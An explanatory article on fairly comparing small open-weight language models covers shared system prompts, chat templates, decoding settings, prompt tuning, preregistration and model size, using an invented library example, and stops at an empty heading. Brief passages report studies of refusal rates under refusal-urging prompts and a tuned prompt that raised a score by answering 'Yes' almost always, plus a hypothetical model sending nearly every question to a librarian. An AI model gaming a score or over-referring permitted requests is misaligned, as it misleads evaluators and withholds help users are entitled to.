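# Comparing small open-weight language models fairly with shared system prompts and a fixed sample of outputs

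## What is being compared, and how the comparison works

A language model is a computer program that generates text by continuing the text it is given. To compare language models, a tester gives two or more of them the same *requests*, which are user messages such as questions or tasks. Each model usually also receives a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation that tells it how to behave. An *output* is one answer from one model to one request under one system prompt, and the tester decides beforehand how many outputs to collect from each model. A *grader* (a person, a program or another language model) scores every output.

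*Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve small models on 240 Arabic test questions. Every question used the same prompt template, which named the subject and the skill under test and asked for an answer in Arabic only. The researchers did not correct or regenerate any answers, so those that broke off halfway or drifted into another language were scored as they were. Three other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came first with an average of 4.548, followed by Aya at 4.371 and C4AI Command Arabic at 4.364. The 0.007 gap between second and third could easily come from the choice of questions, so even a careful ranking like this one needs statistical analysis before it is relied on.

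### Open weights and small models

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model generates. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained weights anyone can download, so they can run the model on their own hardware. Stanford HAI's *What is an Open-Weight Model?* adds that users can study and modify the model.

Often only the weights are open. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a cheaply trained small model, distinguishes open-weight models, whose makers withhold the complete training data or recipe, from "open-recipe" models, whose makers release those too. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a full release of five models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, published in November 2026 with their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate versions. With most other small models, a tester has full control only from the download onwards.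 The tester can find out that one model beats another, but will often have to guess why, and may be unable to check whether the test requests were already in the training data.

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports that some published definitions set an upper limit of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, while others require only that the model run at a practical speed on consumer hardware. The hardware test is more useful here. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model of 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, plus some working memory. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran fourteen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes, but needed two data-centre cards for their three models of 32 to 72 billion.

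People compare small models because they have to pick one. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on sorting users' messages by what the user wants, with an eye to deployments below 9 billion parameters. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) lists what a local model offers in return for its size: it works offline, the user decides which version runs, and no input has to go to another company. (The paper adds that local running does not guarantee privacy, since logs and disks can still leak.)

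With downloaded weights, the tester writes the system prompt and knows exactly what it contains. For an experimenter, this control matters even more than the convenience. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, studied only open models so that no hidden system prompt or post-processing in a company's service could influence the text. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, gathered 407 system prompts from commercial products, most of them leaked or reconstructed. For five of Anthropic's Claude models, they compared the officially published prompt with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. The researchers could not verify that the leaked prompts were complete or accurate, but if they are even roughly right, anyone who compares two chat products is also comparing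 two very long sets of instructions that they cannot see.

### From request to output

Each model comes with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a number. Tokenizers differ, so the same paragraph can be 200 tokens long for one model and 230 for another. If a tester gives every model the same token limit, some models can therefore write more text than others.

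Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A conversation therefore has to be turned into a single sequence first. The *chat template* is the model-specific format that joins the system prompt and the request into that sequence, with special tokens to show who is speaking.

In the guide's example, the system prompt calls for a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate, and the user asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The template puts one marker before the system prompt and another before the request, closes each with an end marker, and finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, explaining in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. Without the last marker, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Even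 models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, can use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones would make their performance drastically worse.

The model then generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and this repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. In most everyday use, the software picks randomly in proportion to the probabilities, and the *temperature* controls how random the pick is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5. As T approaches zero, the chance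 of picking the most likely token approaches 100 percent.

*Decoding settings*, such as temperature and maximum output length, differ considerably between studies. Kwon and Zou sampled at temperature 1, with up to 4,096 tokens per output. Usama and Chang used temperature 0 and a limit of 200 tokens. Random sampling complicates comparisons because the same model can pass a request one time and fail it the next. Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a paper on software for comparing models, that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. Temperature 0 removes most of this variation but perhaps not all. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, notes that outputs can still vary at temperature 0, for instance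 because of how a server groups requests into batches.

### An example with two models

Suppose a public library wants an assistant that runs on its own computer and answers visitors' questions. It has narrowed the choice to two open-weight models, A and B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The staff collect 100 real questions and write one system prompt for both models, telling them to answer in at most three sentences and send legal or medical questions to a librarian. Each model produces one output per question. An output passes if it is correct and follows the system prompt, and otherwise it fails. The example and its figures are invented.

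The experiment yields 200 outputs, and the staff should keep the results as a table with one row for each. Each row records the request number, the model, the system prompt and the score. Chandrahas builds the *evalci* software around nearly the same layout, with an extra column for repeated outputs to one request. The staff should keep the full table even after calculating the two pass rates, because its most useful fact is that both models received the same 100 requests. They can then make a *paired comparison*, checking request by request where one model passed and the other failed.

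The library cares about the questions that visitors will ask next year, and those 100 questions stand in for them. Chandrahas calls an evaluation's result "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity".

To extend the comparison, the staff write a second system prompt that sets out the same rules at greater length, with examples, and run both models again on the same requests. The standard for a pass stays the same, and there are now 400 outputs in total.

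### What "changing only the system prompt" means

Within one model, an experiment like this can change the system prompt and nothing else. The library runs model A under the short prompt and again under the long one, with the same requests, weights, template and decoding settings. If A's pass rate changes by more than chance would explain, the system prompt caused the change.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote system prompts for eight purposes, such as refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of explicitness and in three wordings. They kept the requests fixed while varying the system prompt, so they could attribute a change in one model's behaviour to the prompt rather than to the requests.

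When the library compares A with B under the short prompt, only the prompt stays the same. The weights and the training behind them differ, and usually the tokenizer and the template do too. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* notes that different models expect very different formats. Usama and Chang acknowledge that template differences confound their comparisons between models, but not those within a model.

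Removing the template would not help much. Kwon and Zou gave sixteen models no system prompt, no template and only a topic-free opening such as "Let's break this down," and the model families still produced different kinds of text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming content in 27.1 percent of their outputs, while Meta's Llama models most often produced literary text. Tendencies like these come with the weights, so no choice of format can make two models differ only in quality.

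How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The library will install the weights, tokenizer and template as a package, so it needs to know only whether package A passed more often than package B. A researcher who wants to know whether A's training method is better needs a more controlled comparison, because a difference between the packages could come from any of their parts.

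The study by Gupta and Tanwisuth also shows roughly how the effect of changing the model compares with that of changing the system prompt. They tested 13 models, measuring how well each model's refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones and how ready it was to refuse at all. For each measure they computed partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with one factor after setting aside the other factors' contributions. For separating unsafe requests from safe ones, it was 0.914 for the choice of model and 0.080 for the purpose of the system prompt. For readiness to refuse, it was 0.942 and 0.286. Changing the model mattered far more than changing the prompt, but all 13 models still refused more readily under prompts that urged refusal than under prompts that urged answering. The models ranged from 4 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, however. Two 8-billion-parameter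 models may differ much less, in which case the system prompt could matter as much as the choice between them.

### Three questions for one set of data

With two models and two system prompts, the library has four pass rates.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | a₁ | a₂ |
| Model B | b₁ | b₂ |

"Which model is better?" can mean at least three things here, and each uses the table differently.

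**Which model scores higher under one system prompt?** For the short prompt, the answer is a₁ − b₁. This is the natural question if the library has already settled on its prompt, and Alsubhi and colleagues answered it for their Arabic frame. The answer applies only to that prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on how far scores carry over to other conditions, observes that agreement between repeated runs under one prompt and one model supports conclusions about that prompt and that model only. The tutorial covers language models used as graders, but the reasoning applies equally to models under test. A thousand more outputs under the short prompt would give a very precise estimate of a₁ − b₁ but no information about a₂ − b₂.

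**Which model scores higher across system prompts?** The library compares the averages, (a₁ + a₂)/2 and (b₁ + b₂)/2. To do this, it must decide which prompts to include and how much weight to give each. The tutorial calls the definition of an admissible prompt "a substantive decision, not a technical one". Two prompts by the same member of staff are a small, narrow sample of the prompts a library might write. If the library will only ever use the long prompt, it doesn't need the average.

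**Which model responds more to a change of system prompt?** The quantities to compare are now a₂ − a₁ and b₂ − b₁. Subtract one from the other and the result is the *interaction*, the amount by which the gap between the models changes when the system prompt changes:

(a₂ − a₁) − (b₂ − b₁) = (a₂ − b₂) − (a₁ − b₁)

The interaction depends on the direction of each model's change as well as its size. If the long prompt raises A's pass rate and lowers B's by the same amount, both models respond equally strongly, but the interaction is large because their pass rates move in opposite directions.

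Models differ in how much a prompt changes their outputs. Usama and Chang gave 17 models the same 100 requests under 20 system prompts and measured how much the wording of each model's outputs differed between prompts, with 0 meaning identical text. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.493 and OLMo-2-7B scored 0.683. Size seems to play a part, since *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity to prompts falls as models within one series get larger. But a change in wording doesn't necessarily change a model's score, because the model could reword every answer under the long prompt and still pass the same requests.

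Whether a model's outputs should change with the system prompt depends on how the prompts differ. If the second prompt asks for something new, a good model's outputs should change. The library's long prompt only restates the same rules, so a large change there would suggest that the model's results depend on phrasing.

The answers can easily favor different models. A may lead under both prompts while B gains more from the longer one, and a library that expects to keep improving its prompt might reasonably be interested in B. The choice of question also affects how the tester should run the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but says that whether to use identical prompts and settings depends on what the evaluators want to learn.

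## Choosing a rule of fairness before running anything

The library plans to give models A and B the same system prompt. This is one of at least three ways to make the comparison fair, and the choice among them can change which model wins.

- *Identical text*: both models get the same system prompt, word for word. The staff find out which model does better with those words.
- *Developer defaults*: each model runs with the system prompt and settings that its developer recommends. The staff find out which model does better when they use it as its maker intended.
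- *Equal tuning*: the staff look for the best prompt for each model and spend the same effort on both. They find out which model does better after someone has worked on it.

All of these rules are legitimate, but the staff have to choose one before they see any scores, because someone who has seen the scores can pick the rule that makes their preferred model win.

### How much the prompt can change a ranking

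*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) builds on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmarking framework whose leaderboards typically give every model the same plain prompt. The Stanford team ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks under five prompting methods. The first was HELM's own prompt. The second put the same instruction into the format of DSPy, a software library for building prompts, and the third also asked the model to reason step by step. The last two kept the step-by-step reasoning and added an automatic search, one for worked examples to put in the prompt and the other for both examples and a better instruction.

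The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, gained the most, and OpenAI's o3 Mini gained the least. The table gives their accuracy in percent, both averaged over the seven benchmarks and on one of them, MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

| Prompting method | Qwen3 4B, average | o3 Mini, average | Qwen3 4B, MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 47.8 | 70.9 | 44.9 | 77.1 |
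| Same instruction, DSPy format | 49.3 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 78.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.0 | 72.7 | 66.2 | 76.2 |
| Reasoning and worked examples | 60.3 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 76.5 |
| Reasoning, examples and new instruction | 60.4 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 76.1 |

Very little of this improvement came from rewording the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B gained 23.7 points, of which 21.3 came from step-by-step reasoning and most of the rest from worked examples. In a separate check on medical calculations, the researchers kept the instructions and examples the same and switched the reasoning on or off. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7 percent without reasoning and 21.7 percent with it. o3 Mini probably had so little to gain because it is a reasoning model, already trained to work through a problem before it answers.

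When each model had its best-scoring prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these reversals are uncertain. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 percent under HELM's prompt and trailed it by 78.4 to 80.6 under the best-scoring prompts, but each score has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The automatic searches never used the test questions, but "best-scoring" meant the highest of five scores on those questions, which slightly inflates every model's result. The changes in the size of the gaps are more convincing. On the medical calculations, Claude went from 13 points behind o3 Mini to level with it.

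So a rule about prompts can also determine whether the models may write out their reasoning. The library's system prompt limits answers to three sentences, which leaves little room for reasoning. If A needs to write out its reasoning and B doesn't, the limit favors B. That is fair if visitors need short answers, but if they don't, the staff should reconsider the limit.

### Identical text

The usual argument for giving every model identical text rests partly on a view of what makes a model good. Aali and colleagues quote HELM's creators, who chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that performs well only after someone has found the right phrase is worse and should score lower. Using identical text also takes little work, and anyone can check that the staff did so.

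Giving two models the same prompt can still be unfair if someone refined that prompt on one of them. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested four models on grammar correction. They refined one starting prompt separately for each model, trying about a hundred candidates each time, and then ran every refined prompt on all four. Their score, F0.5, combines the share of a model's corrections that were right with the share of errors it found, and gives more weight to the first.

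| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Refined for Qwen3-8B | 52.28 | 56.66 |
| Refined for Gemini 3 Flash | 23.64 | 59.04 |

Each row compares the models using identical prompt text. Gemini leads by 4 points in one row and by 35 in the other. With Gemini's prompt, Qwen3-8B found only about 7 percent of the errors. The researchers ran that prompt on fifteen sentences at a time and Qwen's on five, which may explain part of the drop. The difference in batch size can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B scored 42.24 and 45.52 with the prompts refined for the other two models, also run on fifteen sentences at a time.

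The library could easily do the same thing by accident. Suppose the staff install A first, write a system prompt, and spend a week revising it until they like A's answers. Then they install B and run it with the same prompt, which they have never adjusted for B. The staff can avoid this by writing the prompt before they run either model, or by reading trial answers from both every time they revise it.

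### Developer defaults

Many people who download a model never write a system prompt, so its default behavior is what matters to them. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the default behavior of 46 models on IFEval++, which takes 541 requests with checkable constraints, such as a minimum number of words, and adds nine close variations of each. A model scores on a request only if it passes all ten versions.

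They used the default system prompt where a developer's chat template included one, as in the Qwen2.5 series. Otherwise they left the system prompt empty, as the developers of some newer reasoning models recommend. They wanted to see each model's default, and arguably best, behavior without introducing their own bias. But they applied this rule only in part, since their standard decoding choice for all models was to take the most likely token every time.

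They also tested the choice by running models under six system prompts: the default, three personas, a Python programmer and an instruction to follow instructions well. The default tended to do best. Some personas lowered the share of requests passed in all ten versions by up to 8.2 percent, and telling the models to follow instructions didn't help. One persona clearly hurt Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B, so a tester who had given both models that persona, in the name of identical text, would have made the gap between them look wider. (The two models differ almost ninefold in size, so two models of 8 billion parameters might not come apart like this.)

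Developers are not neutral, though. Good evidence of this comes from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Many of them take a short instruction with each task, and the main leaderboard uses one supplied by either the benchmark or the model's developer. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) ran six small embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 plausible instructions for each. Most of the models had published scores above the median for these instructions, but on several tasks the BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of their range.

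A more basic difficulty for the library is that no developer's default prompt mentions three sentences or librarians. The staff could still use each developer's recommended temperature and reasoning mode and put their own rules in the system prompt, but that would mix two rules of fairness, and they should say so.

### Equal tuning

An organization that depends on a model will probably tune its prompt, so the relevant scores to compare are the ones after tuning. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave eight models the same one-sentence instruction for solving chess puzzles, then used six automatic optimizers to try to improve it. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 26.3 percent with the original instruction, behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark at about 32 percent. With its best optimizer, it reached 33.9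 percent and overtook both. Four of the eight models, including Luna and Muse Spark, showed no significant gain from any optimizer.

It is hard to define "equal." Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer in its recommended configuration and did not equalize the computing budgets. The choice of optimizer also mattered a great deal. Flash Lite did best with SIMBA, and Qwen3.8 27B did best with GEPA. If they had used only GEPA, Flash Lite would have reached 27.0 percent and stayed behind.

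Even an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal tuning. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested optimizers on five open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, allowing each optimizer 250 calls to the model it was tuning. GEPA used up its calls and returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant," unchanged in 86 percent of runs. The researchers' own optimizer, designed for small budgets, returned it unchanged in 13 percent. The best of the five older methods was different for each of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B. A tester who picks one method and gives both models 250 calls may therefore tune the prompt for one model and leave the other's unchanged.

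The library can avoid most of this by hand. The staff write ten candidate prompts, run all ten on both models, and keep the one that works best for each. Both models then get the same candidates and the same number of outputs, and B isn't the only one to benefit from tricks learned on the other model. The candidates should come from people who haven't spent weeks with one of the models.

The staff then need new requests for the actual comparison, because a prompt that wins on a handful of requests does so partly by chance. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites work by Hu and Tang on systems that repeatedly change their own setup and keep whatever scores better. When these systems chose changes using 16 items, their final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was far smaller.

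Tuning can also raise a score without improving the answers. Xu and Chen used an automatic search to find prompts for Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions about aging. Accuracy rose from 20 percent to about 54 percent on questions that the search had not used, but always giving the same answer would also have scored 54 percent. With the tuned prompts, the model answered "Yes" to the questions about mortality at least 94 percent of the time. At the library, a tuned prompt might lead a model to send nearly every question to a librarian, and the model would still score well if the scoring rule did not penalize this.

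### Which rule for which user

Someone who will use a model as downloaded should want developer defaults. A company that will build a product on one model and keep improving the prompt should want equal tuning, with about as much tuning as it would really do itself. If it plans to spend one afternoon on the prompt, a result obtained after a thousand automatic trials won't help it much.

Using the same system prompt for every model suits people whose prompt is already fixed, perhaps because a regulator or head office wrote it. It also suits anyone who expects to replace the model every few months and wants a prompt that will still work with the next one. Researchers who study how models differ usually want identical prompts too, preferably several of them, because the differences between models can depend on the prompt.

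The library's staff will write one prompt without tuning it for each model, so identical text is the natural choice for them. If they have a spare day, they could repeat the comparison with equal tuning for each model. If the same model wins both times, the rule matters little. If the winner changes, the choice of model depends on how much work they are willing to do. They should still decide beforehand which of the two results they will use to choose.

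### What goes wrong when the scores come first

Suppose that A and B are equally good, and that each model's pass rate averages 70 percent across prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 4 points. (These figures are invented too.) The staff try five wordings on A and keep the best, but try only one on B. If the pass rates follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 4.7 points above 70, so A will seem to lead by that much. Part of the lead is luck and will vanish on new requests. The rest may last because A now has a better prompt than B, but it isn't evidence about which model is better.

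Kostiuk and Enevoldsen measured how much the choice of instructions could change the ranking of their six embedding models. bge-large ranked fifth when every model used its default instructions, and third when it got its best instruction for each task while the others kept their defaults. When they gave one model its best instructions and all the others their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which had ranked last.

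Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present the second scenario as an upper bound, since on a public leaderboard each developer sets only their own model's instruction. They note that it could arise where a single party controls every prompt, as anyone who tests open-weight models at home does. Nobody at the library would deliberately look for B's worst prompt, but an honest tester can still skew the comparison. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. The models they tested have at most 0.6 billion parameters and don't generate text, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to chat models. The mechanism does carry over, because it requires only that scores vary with the prompt and that someone chooses the prompt after seeing the scores.

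### What to write down in advance

Researchers in other fields guard against this with *preregistration*, which means recording a dated plan before collecting any data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, explain that this protects less well with language models because a researcher can run the model at any time. They could try twenty prompts, pick the best, and only then register it as the plan. The paper proposes registering the whole experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried before registering.

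A test of the idea used two tasks with known answers and 11 setups that varied the prompt and the decoding settings. In about 73 percent of cases where a setup produced a false finding on one model, the same setup did not reproduce it on the next model released.

The library has to choose between A and B, so it can't wait for a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can hold back the requests. The staff do all their trial runs on a separate set of perhaps 20 questions and don't run either model on the 100 real ones until the plan is final. This protects the result only if they stick to it, so it helps to give the dated plan to someone outside the project.

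Thomas and colleagues also provide a template for such a plan, and most of it applies to a comparison of two models. The library's version could look like this:

| Item | What the library writes down |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model passes more of our requests under the short prompt? Rule of fairness: identical text. |
| Prompts | The full system prompt, the exact version and chat template of each model, and the decoding settings. |
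| Requests | The file with the 100 questions, and a note that neither model has answered them yet. |
| Sample size | One output per request from each model, 200 in total. Nobody adds requests after seeing scores. |
| Scoring rule | An output passes if it is correct and follows the system prompt. Who grades, and who settles doubtful cases. |
| Exclusions | If the software crashes, one rerun with the same settings, and then a fail. Answers that hit the length limit stay in as they are. |
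| Planned test | A paired comparison of the pass rates, and what the library will do if it finds no clear difference. |

The exclusions deserve more care than they usually get. If B often hits the length limit, dropping the unfinished answers would remove many of its failures and raise its pass rate. A tester who makes that choice after seeing the outputs will know which model it helps. The last entry matters for a similar reason. If the staff agree now to choose the faster model in a near-tie, nobody can later treat a one-point lead as a win.

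When a plan goes wrong, the staff should record what they changed and when. Xu and Chen meant to store digital fingerprints of their final prompts before the first run of one stage of their fourth study, to prove that they hadn't altered the prompts, but they didn't do so in time. They logged the lapse and reported all of that study's results as descriptive only, not as tests of their hypotheses. The library staff can likewise report the answer to any question they think of after seeing the scores, as long as they say that they thought of it then.

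## Matching model size and holding the rest of the setup fixed

The library chose A and B partly because each has about 8 billion parameters. Two models with the same parameter count can still differ several-fold in how much memory they need or how much computation they use for each answer.

### Four meanings of size

Two current open-weight models show how much the measures can differ. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes Qwen3.8 27B as a *dense* model of 27 billion parameters, meaning that it uses all of them to compute every token. Inkling 2 Mini has nearly as many, 26.4 billion, but it is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its groups of parameters ("experts") for any one token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives the number active per token as 3.4 billion. The model also runs its middle layers three times for each token, and the developer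 puts the active count at 5.4 billion when every repeat is included.

The memory a model needs depends on how many bits the computer stores for each parameter. *Quantization* reduces that number, but the model usually loses some accuracy. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, says in its guide *Qwen3.8* that Qwen3.8 27B needs 56 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 31 at 8 bits. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling's weights in a 4-bit format and released them that way.

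| Measure of size | Qwen3.8 27B | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 27 billion | 26.4 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 27 billion | 3.4 billion |
| The same, counting repeated layers | 27 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Memory at roughly 4 bits | 17–19 GB | about 20 GB |
| Tokens written per test task | about 110,000 | about 152,000 |

The token counts in the last row come from *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Computation per answer is roughly the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens written. The two models have almost the same total number of parameters, and both scored 20 on the firm's combined index. The firm estimates that the other model needed about 2.8 times as much computation as Inkling, even though Inkling wrote more text. Multiplying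 the rounded figures in the table gives about 3.6, so the estimate is rough.

Which measure of size to match depends on what limits the user. If the library's computer has 24 gigabytes of memory, it is fair to compare models that fit in it, so comparing Qwen at 4 bits with Inkling is reasonable. If visitors are waiting at a desk, computation per answer matters more than memory.

For a test of factual knowledge, total parameter count is probably the best measure of size to match. Thinking Machines Lab built a research model that can repeat some of its layers a varying number of times. More repeats improved its scores on tests with long inputs but not on tests of facts, and the company concludes that knowledge depends mostly on total parameters.

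None of these measures shows how much training a model has had. Ai2 reports that its 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro was trained on less than half as many tokens as SmolLM3 3B but averages nearly the same score on a set of benchmarks (56.5 against 56.7). A researcher comparing training methods would care about the difference in tokens, but the library can ignore it.

### How reasoning can undo the match

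Suppose A and B are both dense and the library runs both at 16 bits. They now match on parameters and memory but may still differ in computation per answer, because many recent small models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3.8 27B does this by default, at the highest of its three effort levels.

Suppose A answers directly in 100 tokens, while B writes 1,900 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer. The two models have the same number of parameters, but B does about twenty times as much computation. If B wins, the staff can't tell whether it is the better model or won only because it used more computation. The three-sentence rule doesn't prevent this, since it limits only the answer that visitors see.

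Even two models with the same architecture can differ in how many reasoning tokens they write. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) presents a retrained Inkling 2 Mini with the same architecture, tokenizer and chat template. In the company's own tests on nine benchmarks, the retrained model wrote 43.1 percent fewer reasoning tokens than the original, at about the same accuracy.

The simplest remedy is to switch reasoning off in both models, if both allow it. Unsloth notes that the largest open-weight Qwen3.8 model has no non-reasoning mode. The staff could instead leave reasoning on in both models and give them the same time per answer, say ten seconds on the library's computer. This lets a fast model reason more than a slow one, which is fair if waiting time is what the library cares about. Either way, the staff should report the average tokens and seconds per answer next to each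 pass rate.

### Settings to fix and log

Many setup mistakes produce outputs that look like those of a bad model. The table lists the settings the staff should fix before the real run, with the usual signs that one is wrong.

| Setting | What to log | How a mistake shows in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Full name and revision of the download; chat or base version | A base version may continue the question or add new ones instead of answering |
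| Precision and compression | Number format and exact file name | Odd words, wrong details, repetition; mild damage may leave no visible sign |
| Inference software | Name, version and launch command | The same file gives different outputs in another program, or changing a setting has no effect |
| Chat template | The full text that the model received for one request | Stray role markers or other template symbols in the answer |
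| Temperature and related settings | Every value, including the defaults, and the random seed | Endless repetition, rambling, or a sudden change of language |
| Length limit | Maximum tokens for reasoning and for the answer | Answers stop in mid-sentence, or reasoning ends with no answer after it |
| Stop rules | End markers and any phrases that stop generation | The model goes on to write the visitor's next question, or breaks off at a harmless phrase |
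| Reasoning mode | On or off, and the effort level | Reasoning tags in the answer, or very long waits |
| Hosting provider | The library's own machine, or the company and the date | Answers mention today's date although the staff never supplied it |

The length limit is easy to get wrong. Sample code on the Hugging Face page for Qwen3.8 27B limits outputs to 40 tokens, which is enough to show that the model runs. For long agentic tasks, Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final response. Someone who used the sample code in an experiment with reasoning on would get almost no finished answers. Most inference software records whether each output ended at an end marker or at the limit, and the staff should save that in an extra column of their results.

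Some failures are hard to trace to one setting. In *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a user of the SGLang inference program describes Qwen3.8 27B reasoning for 45 to 80 minutes on large coding requests before it wrote any code. The user had already tried low effort, a reasoning budget of 2,048 tokens and different temperatures. The same installation worked very well with reasoning off. One user's post can't show whether the fault lay in the model or the software, but a tester who scored such loops as failures would be grading the model and the software together.

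Compression deserves attention because compressed files of the same model can differ widely in size. Soon after Qwen3.8 27B came out, *we quantized Qwen3.8-27B and compared it with community GGUFs* measured 36 compressed files of the model, 16 made by the testers and 20 from other publishers. The testers' own files ranged from 28.9 down to 8.5 gigabytes. They warn that quality figures from different publishers aren't comparable, because each publisher uses different test text and hardware.

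Unsloth found that one of its 4-bit versions had the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original 96.68 percent of the time on code and 92.15 percent on chat. The wording of a 100-token chat answer is therefore very likely to change, though not necessarily for the worse. The staff should test the files they will install. If they compress only one of the models, the result applies to those two files and not to the models in general.

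Software can also limit the choices. Unsloth's 4-bit version for recent NVIDIA cards runs in vLLM but not in SGLang. Qwen warns that support for its recommended decoding settings varies between programs, so a value in a configuration file may have no effect. A quick check is to set an extremely high temperature and see whether the outputs become incoherent.

Incomplete logs have been a problem even in research on these effects. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism (2026)* examines how settings change the outputs of diffusion language models, which generate text by a different method. Its saved files don't record software versions for every run. In three of its older experiments, the batch size also differed between conditions, so the paper acknowledges that the factor under study may not explain the differences in those experiments.

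### One temperature or each developer's own

Using one temperature for both models doesn't make them equally random, although it is simple and leaves no room for favoritism. Suppose that at some point in an answer, A gives its most likely token a probability of 95 percent and B gives its most likely token 60 percent, with only one alternative in each case. At temperature 1, A picks the alternative 5 percent of the time and B picks it 40 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 removes nearly all the randomness from A, which then picks the alternative about 0.3 percent of the time, but B still picks it about 31 percent of the time.

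Recommended temperatures vary even within one model family. For Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 with reasoning and 0.7 without. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, a page for an older and smaller model, recommends 0.6 with reasoning.

Turning off reasoning changes the other recommended settings too. For Qwen3.8 without reasoning, Qwen recommends a top-p of 0.80, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 80 percent of the probability, and a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Qwen says the penalty reduces endless repetition but can occasionally cause language mixing and slightly worse performance. A tester who wants to follow the developer's recommendation has to copy these settings as well as the temperature.

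Using the same temperature for every model can also favor one of them by accident. On one of its coding benchmarks, Qwen ran nearly all the models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, the values it recommends for Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning. These values may suit the other models just as well, but shared settings aren't necessarily neutral.

For the library, each developer's recommended settings for the same reasoning mode are the better choice, because the staff would run the winner that way. A researcher studying how temperature affects the models needs to test both at the same temperatures, and at more than one. Some models get stuck repeating themselves at temperature 0, and using it for both would also test the library's assistant at a setting visitors may never encounter.

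### The hidden date

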